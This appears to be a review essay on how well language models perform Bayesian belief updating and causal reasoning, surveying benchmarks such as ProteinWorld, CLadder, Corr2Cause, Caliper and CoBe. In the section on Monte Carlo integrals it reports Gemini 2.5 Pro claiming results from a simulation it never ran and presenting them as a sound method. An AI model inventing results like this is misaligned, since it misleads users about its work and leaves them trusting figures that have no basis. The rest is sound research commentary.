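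Models may have memorised the answer to the well-known mammogram problem, but they still make mistakes on less familiar ones. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy overall, with the remaining errors concentrated in questions that needed Bayesian reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on poker, where an opponent's bets are evidence about their cards. Across 1,084 estimates, the model's probabilities were slightly closer to those calculated without the bets than to those calculated with them.

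### Bets that lose whatever happens

Asking whether a model updates its probabilities correctly only makes sense if those probabilities are coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested coherence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose money in every possible outcome. The Dutch book argument assumes that anyone who gives an event a probability of q is willing to buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

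Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election at 50%. In a separate conversation, it put the chance of somebody other than a Democrat winning at 55%. At those prices, it would pay $1.05 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out $1. In general, if someone holds s_j tickets on event j (a negative number means they sold them), their total gain is

Σ_j s_j × (I_j − q_j)

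where I_j is 1 if event j happens and 0 if it doesn't. A Dutch book exists if some choice of the s_j makes this sum negative in every outcome, which is possible exactly when the probabilities violate the axioms of probability.

Filbry and colleagues tested three rules on ten sets of forecasting questions each:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. If the model sells the first ticket and buys the second, it loses 20 cents or $1.20.
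- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when the question asked about a death toll in "four figures".

When each question was asked in a separate conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B (an open model from Google) and Qwen 2.5 32B broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. They did far better within a single conversation, where they could see their earlier answers. Gemini was incoherent in three of the 30 sets and Gemma in one.

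The failure rate for separate conversations is probably somewhat too high. Filbry and colleagues counted any violation, however small, and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model whose answers vary between 30% and 35% could contradict itself by chance. Some of the paired questions also differ slightly in meaning. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's 70% for blocking restrictions on postal ballots and 60% for striking them down are coherent, although the paper lists them as a violation. But the same questions produced few violations within one conversation. When its earlier answer of 50% is in the conversation, a model can subtract that from 100%, which requires knowing the rule but not having a stable estimate for the election.

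Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, tested a case in between, in which the model saw only its seven most recent answers. They had GPT-5 simulate 553 people from an earlier study, matched by age, gender, education and state. Each simulated participant gave 78 probabilities about who would win which states in the 2020 US presidential election. On average, GPT-5's probabilities for Trump and Biden winning a state added up to within 0.004 percentage points of 100%, while the real participants' were off by 25 points. GPT-5 did worse on combinations, judging one such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri more likely than one of its parts in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for the real participants.

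The questions about single states came first, so the model could no longer see most of those answers when it judged the combinations. That may explain some of the errors, but GPT-5's probabilities for the four possible outcomes in two states added up to almost exactly 100%, even though those questions came in random order. The model favoured Trump in Georgia, which Biden won, so it wasn't simply recalling the election results.

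*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests coherence with the law of iterated expectation, which requires the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, to equal the prior. A mammogram is positive for 9.8% of women, who then have a 9.2% chance of cancer. The other 90.2% have a chance of about 0.11%. The weighted average is 1%, the same as before the test. If a model accepts these rates of positive and negative results but raises the probability to 90% after a positive one, its average is about 9%, which is inconsistent with a prior of 1%.

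Larger models seem to update more coherently, according to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). Comparing a model's posterior with a correct one is a stronger test than checking coherence, because a model can pass every coherence test and still be badly wrong about the world.

### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues made that comparison in two settings. In the first, a model plays 20 Questions, trying to identify an animal by asking yes/no questions. It keeps a list of candidates and, after each answer, rates how well each animal fits all the answers so far. A program rescales the ratings to add up to 1. Animals rated below 0.2 drop out, and the model proposes new ones. Strict Bayesian updating wouldn't allow new candidates, but no initial list could contain every animal.

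The reference posterior comes from the model's own answers to simpler questions. Suppose that when the model plays an otter, it answers "Does it live in water?" with yes 90% of the time, and when it plays a bear, 30%. For "Does it mainly eat fish?", the figures are 90% and 60%. If the two animals start out equally likely and both answers are yes, the odds in favour of the otter should be (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.6), or 4.5 to 1. The test checks whether the model's overall ratings match these odds. It measures only consistency, so a model that answered the simpler questions wrongly could still do well.

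The second setting, ProteinWorld, has correct answers that don't depend on the model. The prompt describes several classes of invented proteins, with a prior probability for each class, the distribution of every attribute within each class, and a formula for how each experiment's result depends on the attributes. A language model made up the names and a program drew the numbers at random, so the model being tested couldn't have memorised anything useful. There were five worlds, each with eight classes, eight attributes and six possible experiments.

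In the simple version, an experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. In a smaller example from the paper, four proteins have equal priors, and an experiment measures an attribute as −1.4657. For Xylocorein, this attribute has a normal distribution with mean −0.7836 and variance 0.4302, so the observed value has a density of 0.354. For Nebulase, the mean is 0.9432 and the variance 0.8075, so the density is 0.012. The density is close to zero for the other two proteins. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7% with it.

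The models also chose which experiment to run or question to ask. The best choice has the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount its result would reduce uncertainty about the answer. With eight equally likely animals, a question that splits them into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information, whereas "Is it an otter?" provides about 0.54 bits. Wrong probabilities lead to poor choices. For example, if a model assigns all the probability to one animal, every question has an expected gain of zero, so the model has no basis for choosing between them.

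Filbry and colleagues therefore compared each model with two Bayesian references. The first updated correctly on the evidence the model had collected, so the model's KL divergence from it shows how well the model updated. The second also chose its own experiments. Comparing the probabilities that it and the model gave to the true answer shows the overall effect of the model's errors.

Without reasoning, all five open models had large KL divergences after only a few experiments in both settings. Their final probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points below the Bayesian agent's. On 20 Questions, the weakest models ended up giving the true answer a probability close to zero. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but got its probability wrong, as with Gemma's 64.3%.

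Three of the models had a reasoning mode, and turning it on greatly improved their results. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their KL divergence was close to zero for any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. On 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent with its own answers for about ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld occurred when a model made an arithmetic mistake or ran out of tokens before rescaling the probabilities. Models often wasted thousands of tokens checking an answer that was already right.

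### Simulations that never ran

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another and the experiments give noisy results. To find the likelihood of a result, one has to average over every combination of attributes that a protein might have:

P(y | protein) = ∫ P(y | a) × P(a | protein) da

There is no exact formula for this integral. The standard approach is Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random sets of attributes and averaging the likelihoods. In an example with four proteins and two experimental results, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the following posteriors:

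| | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

With reasoning only, the model set up the problem correctly, identified that the integral had no exact solution and chose Monte Carlo simulation. It had no access to code, so it couldn't run one. According to Google's summary of its reasoning, it proceeded as though it could and reported the results. Its posterior has a total variation distance of 0.59 from the reference. A user who read only the explanation would have seen a sound method and had no reason to distrust the figures.

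Telling the model not to simulate stopped the invention but led to another error. The model replaced the distributions of some attributes with their averages and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. Ruling out candidates is especially harmful when more evidence is to come, because no later result can raise a probability of zero.

When it could run code, Gemini wrote a program that drew a million samples per protein. Its total variation distance from the reference was less than 0.02, consistent with random error in the two simulations. Gemini also matched the Bayesian agent over full runs of six experiments. Without code access, Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and went straight to approximating by hand, so not every reasoning model invents results.

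Filbry and colleagues conclude that models with suitable tools could already do complex belief updating in scientific discovery. ProteinWorld supports part of that claim by showing that a language model can turn a long description of a probability model into a correct calculation without being told which method to use. But a biologist doesn't start out knowing the distribution of every attribute and the error of every instrument, and estimating those may be most of the work.

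### When the model supplies the numbers

If the prompt doesn't contain the probabilities, someone can ask the model for a prior and for the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis, and then have a program apply Bayes' rule. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated research, defends this approach with an example in which a model gave a hypothesis a high probability before seeing new experimental evidence. When asked directly for an updated probability, the model gave 0.51, as if it had no prior. Combining its prior with the evidence by formula gave 0.74.

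Applying Bayes' rule can also make a model's answer worse. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account and measured how far each result was from the Bayesian update. Filbry and colleagues explain that this update was the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses. Some of the methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updating.

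Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. The mammogram problem shows how such errors could make Bayes' rule less accurate than a direct answer. If a model wrongly estimates that only 1% of healthy women test positive, applying Bayes' rule to that figure gives a 48% chance of cancer. If its training text also said that most positive mammograms are false alarms, the model might answer 10% when asked directly, which contradicts its own numbers but is much closer to the truth. Multiplying likelihoods can also count the same evidence twice, as with the two mammograms that detect one cyst.

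How much of the calculation a program should do depends on how good the model's inputs are, which can change between model generations. BED-LLM, a system for 20 Questions that other researchers published in 2026, uses the model only to supply candidate animals, questions and the probability of each yes or no, and a program does the rest. Filbry and colleagues compared it with a single prompt with instructions for the model to do the whole procedure itself. Three recent reasoning models identified animals about as well with the single prompt, and better at some points in the game. But the model asked its questions one at a time in a single conversation, and answers from separate conversations often clash. A research project that runs over weeks therefore still needs a written record of its current probabilities, which Filbry and colleagues also recommend.

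Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet update probabilities consistently with their own estimates. The models were given a scenario with a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery, and these shares can be used to calculate what the second estimate should have been.

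Both models came close to the calculated answer, but in at least 99% of trials they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Given that estimate, whoever operated must be the doctor regardless of the prior, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the models use base rates. The order of the questions had a strong effect. Claude gave a posterior of 100% all 210 times when it estimated the surgery rates first, but its median was 95% when it estimated them last. Writing down that nurses never operate apparently led it to conclude that the person who operated had to be the doctor.

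The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to how the models judged a hypothetical person who had reasoned the way they did. They rated that person as incompetent and immoral, even more harshly than human participants had. The moral rating doesn't violate any axiom of probability, and it can be reasonable to judge a true statement unkind. The competence rating is more concerning, because a model that reviews other people's estimates could mark down a correct one for relying on a base rate that people find offensive. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

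### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

Models can also learn to update from examples. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the model picked one of three flights and then found out which one the user wanted. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user had one of 624 possible sets of preferences, which the model had to infer from the user's choices.

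The reference, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with all 624 sets equally likely and updates their probabilities after every choice. It improved steadily over the five rounds, while most of the language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, hardly improved after the first. Using thirty rounds, giving the flights' features as numbers, or prompting the models to reason step by step didn't help much.

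Differences in the tasks and models may explain why that last result seems to conflict with the success of reasoning in ProteinWorld. The flight prompts contained no list of possible users and no probabilities. The models were also older, and Qiu and colleagues did not test any trained specifically to reason.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small open models in two ways. One version of each model learned to imitate an "oracle" that knew the user's preferences and always picked the right flight. The other learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Both versions improved a great deal, but the models trained on the Assistant did better, and they made the same choice as the Assistant about 80% of the time.

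Training on the Assistant's guesses works better than training on the oracle's right answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. This is probably because the oracle's choices depend on information the model can't see. Suppose the evidence so far gives the first flight a 50% probability of being the user's favourite, and the others 30% and 20%. The oracle then picks the first flight in only half of such cases, whereas the Assistant always picks it. The model could work out the 50% from the oracle's choices if it had endless examples, but the Assistant's choices show the best guess straight away. The same gap in knowledge between expert and imitator causes the delusions that Ortega and colleagues described, although here the user's actual choice corrects the model after every round.

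The skill carried over to hotel recommendations and, to a lesser extent, to shopping for real products, where the range of possible preferences is too large to write out a Bayesian model. It also carried over to 500 human participants. The original models did well with them from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, but didn't improve as they learned more about each person. The models that had learned from the Assistant did improve, and outperformed the Assistant itself. The Assistant's calculation assumes that people choose according to the preferences they state, which they don't always do, so this is another case where exact updating on a wrong model does worse than a more approximate method.

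Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined what the training changed inside one of these models, Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the Assistant agreed with the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the oracle. The original model agreed about a third of the time, which is chance level. The Assistant-trained version's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the Assistant's first choice, it put 52% of its probability on the Assistant's second choice and 17% on the third.

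Simple linear classifiers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the network's middle layers. They were more accurate for the version trained on the Assistant than for the one trained on the oracle, and could recover almost nothing from the original model. Information can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also altered these internal estimates. Inserting a different prior changed the recommendations somewhat, but no single layer or token accounted for the effect. Copying the estimates from the Assistant-trained version into the oracle-trained version made the latter agree with the Assistant more often, though still less often than the Assistant-trained version did. The oracle-trained version apparently had poorer estimates and also used them less well.

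### Is learning from a prompt a form of Bayesian inference?

According to one theory, predicting text already teaches a model to update its beliefs, with no need for a special teacher. *Everything Is Prediction* summarises the argument. Suppose every training document has a hidden property z, such as its topic or the task it demonstrates. The best possible prediction of the next token is then

P(next | text so far) = Σ_z P(next | z) × P(z | text so far)

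The last factor is a posterior over z, so a model that predicts as well as possible must act as if it were inferring what kind of document the text comes from.

For example, suppose half of the training documents list flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the other half list flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A new document begins heads, heads, tails. The first coin produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and the second with probability 0.032, so the posterior for the first coin is 80%. The probability that the next flip is heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The training penalty is lowest when the model predicts 68%, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule into it.

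Transformers trained from scratch on data of this kind behave much as the theory predicts. Filbry and colleagues cite several studies in which such networks approximate Bayesian inference. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes work by Akyürek and colleagues in which, as the networks' capacity grew, their predictions approached those of Bayesian estimators.

General-purpose language models fit the theory less well. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models shown the flips of a biased coin broadly followed Bayesian updates, and that most of the error came from poor priors. Other tests check for properties that any Bayesian predictor must have. For example, the order of the coin flips shouldn't affect the prediction, because heads, tails, heads is exactly as likely as heads, heads, tails, whatever the coin's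 bias. Yet language models' predictions change with the order of the examples in a prompt. Filbry and colleagues cite work by Kossen and colleagues (2024) showing that models weight evidence by its position, and by Chlon and colleagues, who conclude that models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders. A user who presents the evidence in just one order may therefore not get a Bayesian prediction.

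Another test uses the martingale property, the law of iterated expectation applied to predictions. After heads, heads, tails, the prediction for heads is 68%. It rises to 76.5% if the next flip is heads and falls to 50% if it is tails. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the probability of each flip, is again 68%. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck, Wang and Holmes showed in 2024 that language models violate this property in controlled experiments, with both yes/no data and normally distributed numbers.

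*From Drift to Coherence* tests models on multiple-choice questions. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in the prompt, while the researchers track its next-token probabilities. In a Bayesian model, those probabilities may change during a single run, but their average across runs should stay the same. The tested models' probabilities drifted at first and settled after enough repetitions. Putting an answer into the prompt at the start made them settle sooner, and fine-tuning reduced the drift without lowering accuracy.

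These failures don't quite refute the theory, which is about optimal prediction of the training text. Order matters in ordinary writing because a later sentence may correct an earlier one. People who make up lists of coin flips also avoid long runs, so a perfect predictor of such lists should expect tails after four heads. A model can therefore be a good Bayesian about documents but still update badly on flips of a user's real coin. The fine-tuned flight models fit this explanation. Their training data came from users whose preferences stayed the same from round to round, and when Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the rounds, the models' accuracy didn't change significantly.

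The theory also concerns what a network computes when it predicts a single token, but reasoning models get ProteinWorld right by writing out the densities, multiplying by the prior and dividing by the total. Without reasoning, the same models got the posterior badly wrong, even though their prompts contained the same information. Whatever implicit inference they learned from text was not enough to replace the written calculation.

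## Experiments on causal questions with known answers

To predict the effect of an action, a model needs more than Bayes' rule. It has to work out the causal graph (which variables affect which), choose a formula that fits the graph, and do the arithmetic. It can also skip these steps and answer based on text about the subject in its training data. Researchers who make up the graph and the probabilities know the right answer, but an accuracy score alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

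### A question about freckles

CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, contains about 10,000 yes/no questions across Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. Each question comes from a structural causal model. A program turns the model into a short story with percentages and calculates the answer. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) includes an example about a drug treatment. Among patients not assigned a treatment, 18% take all their drugs and 30% have freckles. Among those assigned one, 59% take all their drugs and 29% have freckles. The question is whether taking the drugs increases the chance of freckles.

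1. Draw the graph. Assignment affects whether patients take the drugs, which may affect freckles. Something unobserved affects both drug-taking and freckles.
2. Find a formula. The unobserved factor is a confounder, and nobody can adjust for a variable without data on it. But assignment affects freckles only through drug-taking and shares no cause with freckles. Any difference in freckles between the two groups must therefore come from the difference in drug-taking. Statisticians call a variable like this an instrument.
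3. Do the arithmetic. Assignment raises drug-taking by 41 percentage points and lowers freckles by 1. If the drugs affect everyone alike, their effect is −0.01 / 0.41, or about −2.4 points, so the answer is no.

(CLadder treats the percentages as exact, though in a real trial a one-point difference could easily be chance.) A model that ignores the figures and assumes that drugs don't cause freckles would also answer no and get the same mark.

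In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62% of CLadder's questions correctly and Meta's first LLaMA model 44%, while guessing gets about half right. Yu and Zhou tested newer models on the questions about interventions, and Llama 3.3 70B got 71%, Qwen3-Max 64% and DeepSeek-V3.2 61%. These scores may understate the progress since 2023, because the newer models had to answer with a single word and so had to get through all three steps before writing anything. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, also point out that CLadder requires calculation, so some wrong answers may come from arithmetic errors rather than causal ones.

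### Arrows from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced another benchmark, Corr2Cause. Models are given every correlation and independence among two to six variables and must decide whether a causal claim follows. The variables are called A, B, C and so on, and the questions involve no arithmetic. A program found the right answers by generating all the possible causal graphs and grouping those that imply the same correlations and independencies. A claim is valid only if it holds for every graph in the group that matches the given information.

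Suppose A and B both correlate with C but are independent of each other. A and B would correlate if they were connected by a chain through C or if C caused both. Only the collider A → C ← B fits, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. If all three variables correlate but A and B are independent given C, three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. A causes C in only one of them, so the same claim is invalid. Of the 90 items with three variables, three are valid, and all three are about the collider. The reasoning relies on the prompt's assumption that there are no hidden variables, which would rarely be safe with real data.

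Jin and colleagues scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall. Of the claims GPT-4 called valid, 21% were valid (its precision), and it found 48% of the valid claims (its recall). Its F1 was 29, compared with 20 for random guessing, but that is barely better than the 26 a model would score by calling every claim valid. Prompting models to reason step by step, with worked examples, gave similar results.

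The best fine-tuned model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 95, but its score fell to 55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims and to 68 when they renamed the variables, so that A became Z and B became Y. The model had evidently relied at least partly on the phrasing of the training items. All these results come from models that existed by 2023, so they are weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

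A model that called every claim invalid would have been right 85% of the time, although its F1 score would be zero. A very cautious model can therefore look accurate. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring valid designs, such as randomised trials and natural experiments, separately from traps, such as confounding and reverse causation. Its 5,147 cases also test whether a model can identify the missing fact that would settle an unclear case. Answering that more research is needed doesn't count unless the model names the problem. Some cases have a second version in which the user pushes back, to test whether the model abandons a correct judgement.

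### What the names give away

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, took the opposite approach to Corr2Cause by giving models the names of two variables and no data. The model had to choose which variable affects the other, such as altitude or temperature. GPT-4 was right for 97% of the pairs in a standard collection, 13 percentage points better than existing algorithms.

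The collection had been online for years, and Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reproduce parts of it from memory, so the model may have seen the answers. Even if it hadn't, the result measures causal knowledge learned from text, which fits the "causal parrots" thesis. Such knowledge is still useful to an analyst who has only correlations, but a test of whether a model can reason about causes must keep the variable names from revealing the answer.

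### Replacing "smoking" with X1

Yu and Zhou designed Caliper to do this. They replaced the names of CLadder's variables with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, and left the percentages alone. A model that calculates its answer should do equally well on both versions. Five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, answered 500 questions at each level:

| | Original words | Placeholders | Drop in points |
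|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

The drops are calculated from unrounded scores. Nine larger models, with 70 billion to about a trillion parameters, lost an average of 6.7 points on the intervention questions, falling from 64.2% to 57.5%. Among the small models, the drop was largest for plain questions about whether one thing increases another, from 72% to 61%. The change also depended on the topic, with accuracy falling by 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for smoking, but rising by 9 for stories about water. Replacing the names made no difference in a separate set of CLadder questions, where the names are invented words.

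Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning once familiar words are removed. The results suggest that models that answer immediately rely on familiar words, but Yu and Zhou's broader conclusion is much less certain.

Both comparisons that showed no drop involve models that were already close to guessing. On association questions, the models got 50.8% right with the original words, so their accuracy had little room to drop. On the questions with invented words, Qwen2.5 7B answered no every time, Mistral 7B answered yes 92% of the time, and the other three models scored near chance. A model that can't do a task would also show no drop, so the missing drops don't prove that familiar words cause the effect, although Yu and Zhou take them as proof.

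The questions may also have lacked a graph. Yu and Zhou write that the graph stays in the question, but none of the three examples they print describes one. The placeholders are numbered in order of first appearance, and X1 is the first variable in the printed text of all three examples, so apparently no description of the graph came before it. If so, the models had to guess the graph from the variable names, which is easy for a treatment, a drug and freckles but impossible for X1, X2 and X3. Replacing the names would then remove information needed to answer intervention questions but not association questions, which would produce the same pattern as in the table.

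Some of the replacements also went wrong. One question gives figures for people who drink coffee and people who don't, then asks whether drinking coffee makes a ringing alarm more likely. The program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the figures were still about people who "drink coffee" while the question was about "X2 coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge such errors but consider them too minor to explain the results.

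The models also had little opportunity to reason. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model Yu and Zhou tested, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, about half the average loss for the other large models, although about a fifth of its replies contained no usable answer. They also tried a step-by-step prompt on the small models, but cut the replies off after 256 tokens, and nearly half contained no yes or no. Showing the models five sample questions with answers worked better for Qwen2.5 14B, the largest of the five small models, which then got 72% of the placeholder questions right, compared with 64% of the original questions without samples. So at least one fairly small model can answer most of these questions without familiar words.

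Caliper's largest drops came from two other benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, which consist of everyday questions about causes and consequences. The small models that still gave varied answers lost 27 points on CRASS and 11 on e-CARE, and the large models lost 30 and 18. In these questions, Yu and Zhou replaced every noun with a placeholder. If a question asked what would have happened had a vase fallen on a mattress instead of concrete, nobody could answer it with X1, X2 and X3 in place of the vase, the concrete and the mattress. On e-CARE, the share of right answers that turned wrong rose from 21% for questions with at most two replaced nouns to 37% for those with eight or more, as one would expect if the nouns were needed to answer. Giving the altered questions to people would show how much of the drop comes from this missing information.

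### Stories that contradict common knowledge

A better test keeps the words but uses cases where common knowledge suggests the wrong answer. Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o short stories built on chains of events. In one, a woman's stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which makes her cheerful, and her cheerfulness improves her thinking, so in this story the job does lead to happiness. GPT-4o generally answered such questions correctly only when the story agreed with what the model had learned in training.

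GPT-4o also relied on the order in which the text mentioned events. One story says that a fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, which took place because of an art exhibition. Each cause comes after its effect in the text, and GPT-4o often got the direction of causation wrong in stories like this. Neither step-by-step prompting nor examples made much difference. The stories were clear enough, since three graduate students who read only the text recovered the right order of events for more than 98% of a sample of 150 stories.

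GPT-4o did far better when it first wrote out the whole causal graph and a program then read the answer from that graph. For chains narrated backwards, accuracy was about 50% higher than with the other methods and as good as for chains narrated forwards. But the improvement disappeared when GPT-4o was given both the story and its own graph and had to answer the question itself. So it could extract the graph from the story but didn't rely on it when answering.

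Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, set a different trap with pairs of similar questions that have opposite answers. One pair is about umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon. Higher umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams during the monsoon, but the monsoon does increase both. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on one question from each pair and tested it on the other:

| | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on reasoning and answers |
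|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 53% | 52% | 89% |
| Chain | 61% | 64% | 69% |
| Collider | 63% | 66% | 86% |

The model trained on answers alone seems to have learned almost nothing useful from them, since it did about as well as before. Wang and colleagues read the middle column as a sign that this training teaches a model to match wording, but a model that copied the answer of the most similar training question would get nearly everything wrong.

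The gain from reasoning is also hard to interpret. The questions don't state the graph, so the model has to know facts such as that umbrellas don't block roads. The reasoning in the training data came from templates, such as a line saying there is no directed path from X to Y. Perhaps the model learned to sort events into a few familiar structures and write the matching line. When Wang and colleagues put irrelevant sentences before the reasoning in the training data, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points. It fell by only 9 when training gradually shifted to penalising only wrong answers, not errors in the reasoning text.

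### Two causes of one effect

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave 11 tasks about a collider to more than 20 models and compared their answers with those of 48 students from an earlier study. Each task describes two independent causes of one effect, and the answer is a probability from 0 to 100. The tasks don't give base rates or the strengths of the causes, so no single number is correct, but the graph still determines how some of the answers should relate to one another.

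Suppose that each cause is present half the time and produces the effect with a probability of 0.8, and that unmentioned causes produce it with a probability of 0.1. With C₁ and C₂ equal to 1 if a cause is present and 0 if it is absent,

P(effect | C₁, C₂) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.2^(C₁ + C₂)

If the effect occurred without the second cause, the probability of the first cause is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10), or 89%. If the second cause was present, it already accounts for the effect, and the probability of the first falls to 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82), or 54%. This drop of 35 percentage points is called explaining away. If nobody knows whether the effect occurred, knowing about the second cause should not change the probability of the first.

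The students' estimates dropped by only about 10 points, and *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports a human figure of zero. The students also let one cause influence their estimate of the other when they knew nothing about the effect. Most of the models showed stronger explaining away than the students and kept the causes independent. Older models did worse. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) found no explaining away in GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro, but a strong effect in GPT-4o.

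Dettki and colleagues also replaced the names with random ten-character strings and added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers hardly changed under any combination of these conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less stable when it answered directly, but step-by-step reasoning made it far more consistent. These results are better evidence about unfamiliar names than Caliper's, because the prompt states every causal link, so changing the names removes no information about the graph.

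The students' weak explaining away may not be a mistake. If unmentioned causes produce the effect half the time, and each named cause also has a strength of 0.5, the correct drop is only 6 points. Dettki and colleagues fitted a model to the answers, and the fit suggests that people give more weight to unmentioned causes than most language models do. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the named causes as almost the only ones. That is reasonable in a puzzle but would be dangerous in a diagnosis. The students' other departure is harder to defend, since they had been told that the causes were independent.

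### Effects along a path

Jacqueline Maasch and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, tested whether models combine causal effects correctly. Suppose X affects Y only through C. X is necessary and sufficient for C if C happens with X and wouldn't happen without it. If causes never prevent their effects and chance acts separately on each link, the probability that X is necessary and sufficient for Y is the product of the probabilities for the two links. Probabilities of 0.8 for the link from X to C and 0.5 for the link from C to Y give 0.4 for the path from X to Y.

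Maasch and colleagues check a model's answers against both the truth and one another to distinguish errors about individual causal links from errors in combining them. If two links have true values of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the correct combined value is their product, 0.4. A model that answers 0.7, 0.5 and 0.35 has one link wrong but combines them correctly, while one that answers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 has both links right but combines them incorrectly. The researchers tested Llama, Phi and GPT models on a mathematical word problem. Errors increased with the complexity of the causal path for every model except o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

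### Rewriting what happened

Current reasoning models did much worse on *CoBe*, a test of counterfactuals in ordinary prose. Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues wrote 2,377 short scenarios and had models rewrite each one as if one event had been different. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation, and the model has to rewrite the text as if he had recommended physiotherapy. The bone should still be broken, because the surgeon's decision doesn't change the injury, and the staff should be alarmed by the recommendation. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the bone was intact and that the staff processed the referral as usual.

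The model's rewrite answers a question about association. Patients referred for physiotherapy usually don't have a broken thigh bone, so the model described a typical physiotherapy patient instead of the same patient after a different decision. Raghavan and colleagues wanted a text for teaching staff about reporting errors, but the rewrite no longer contained an error.

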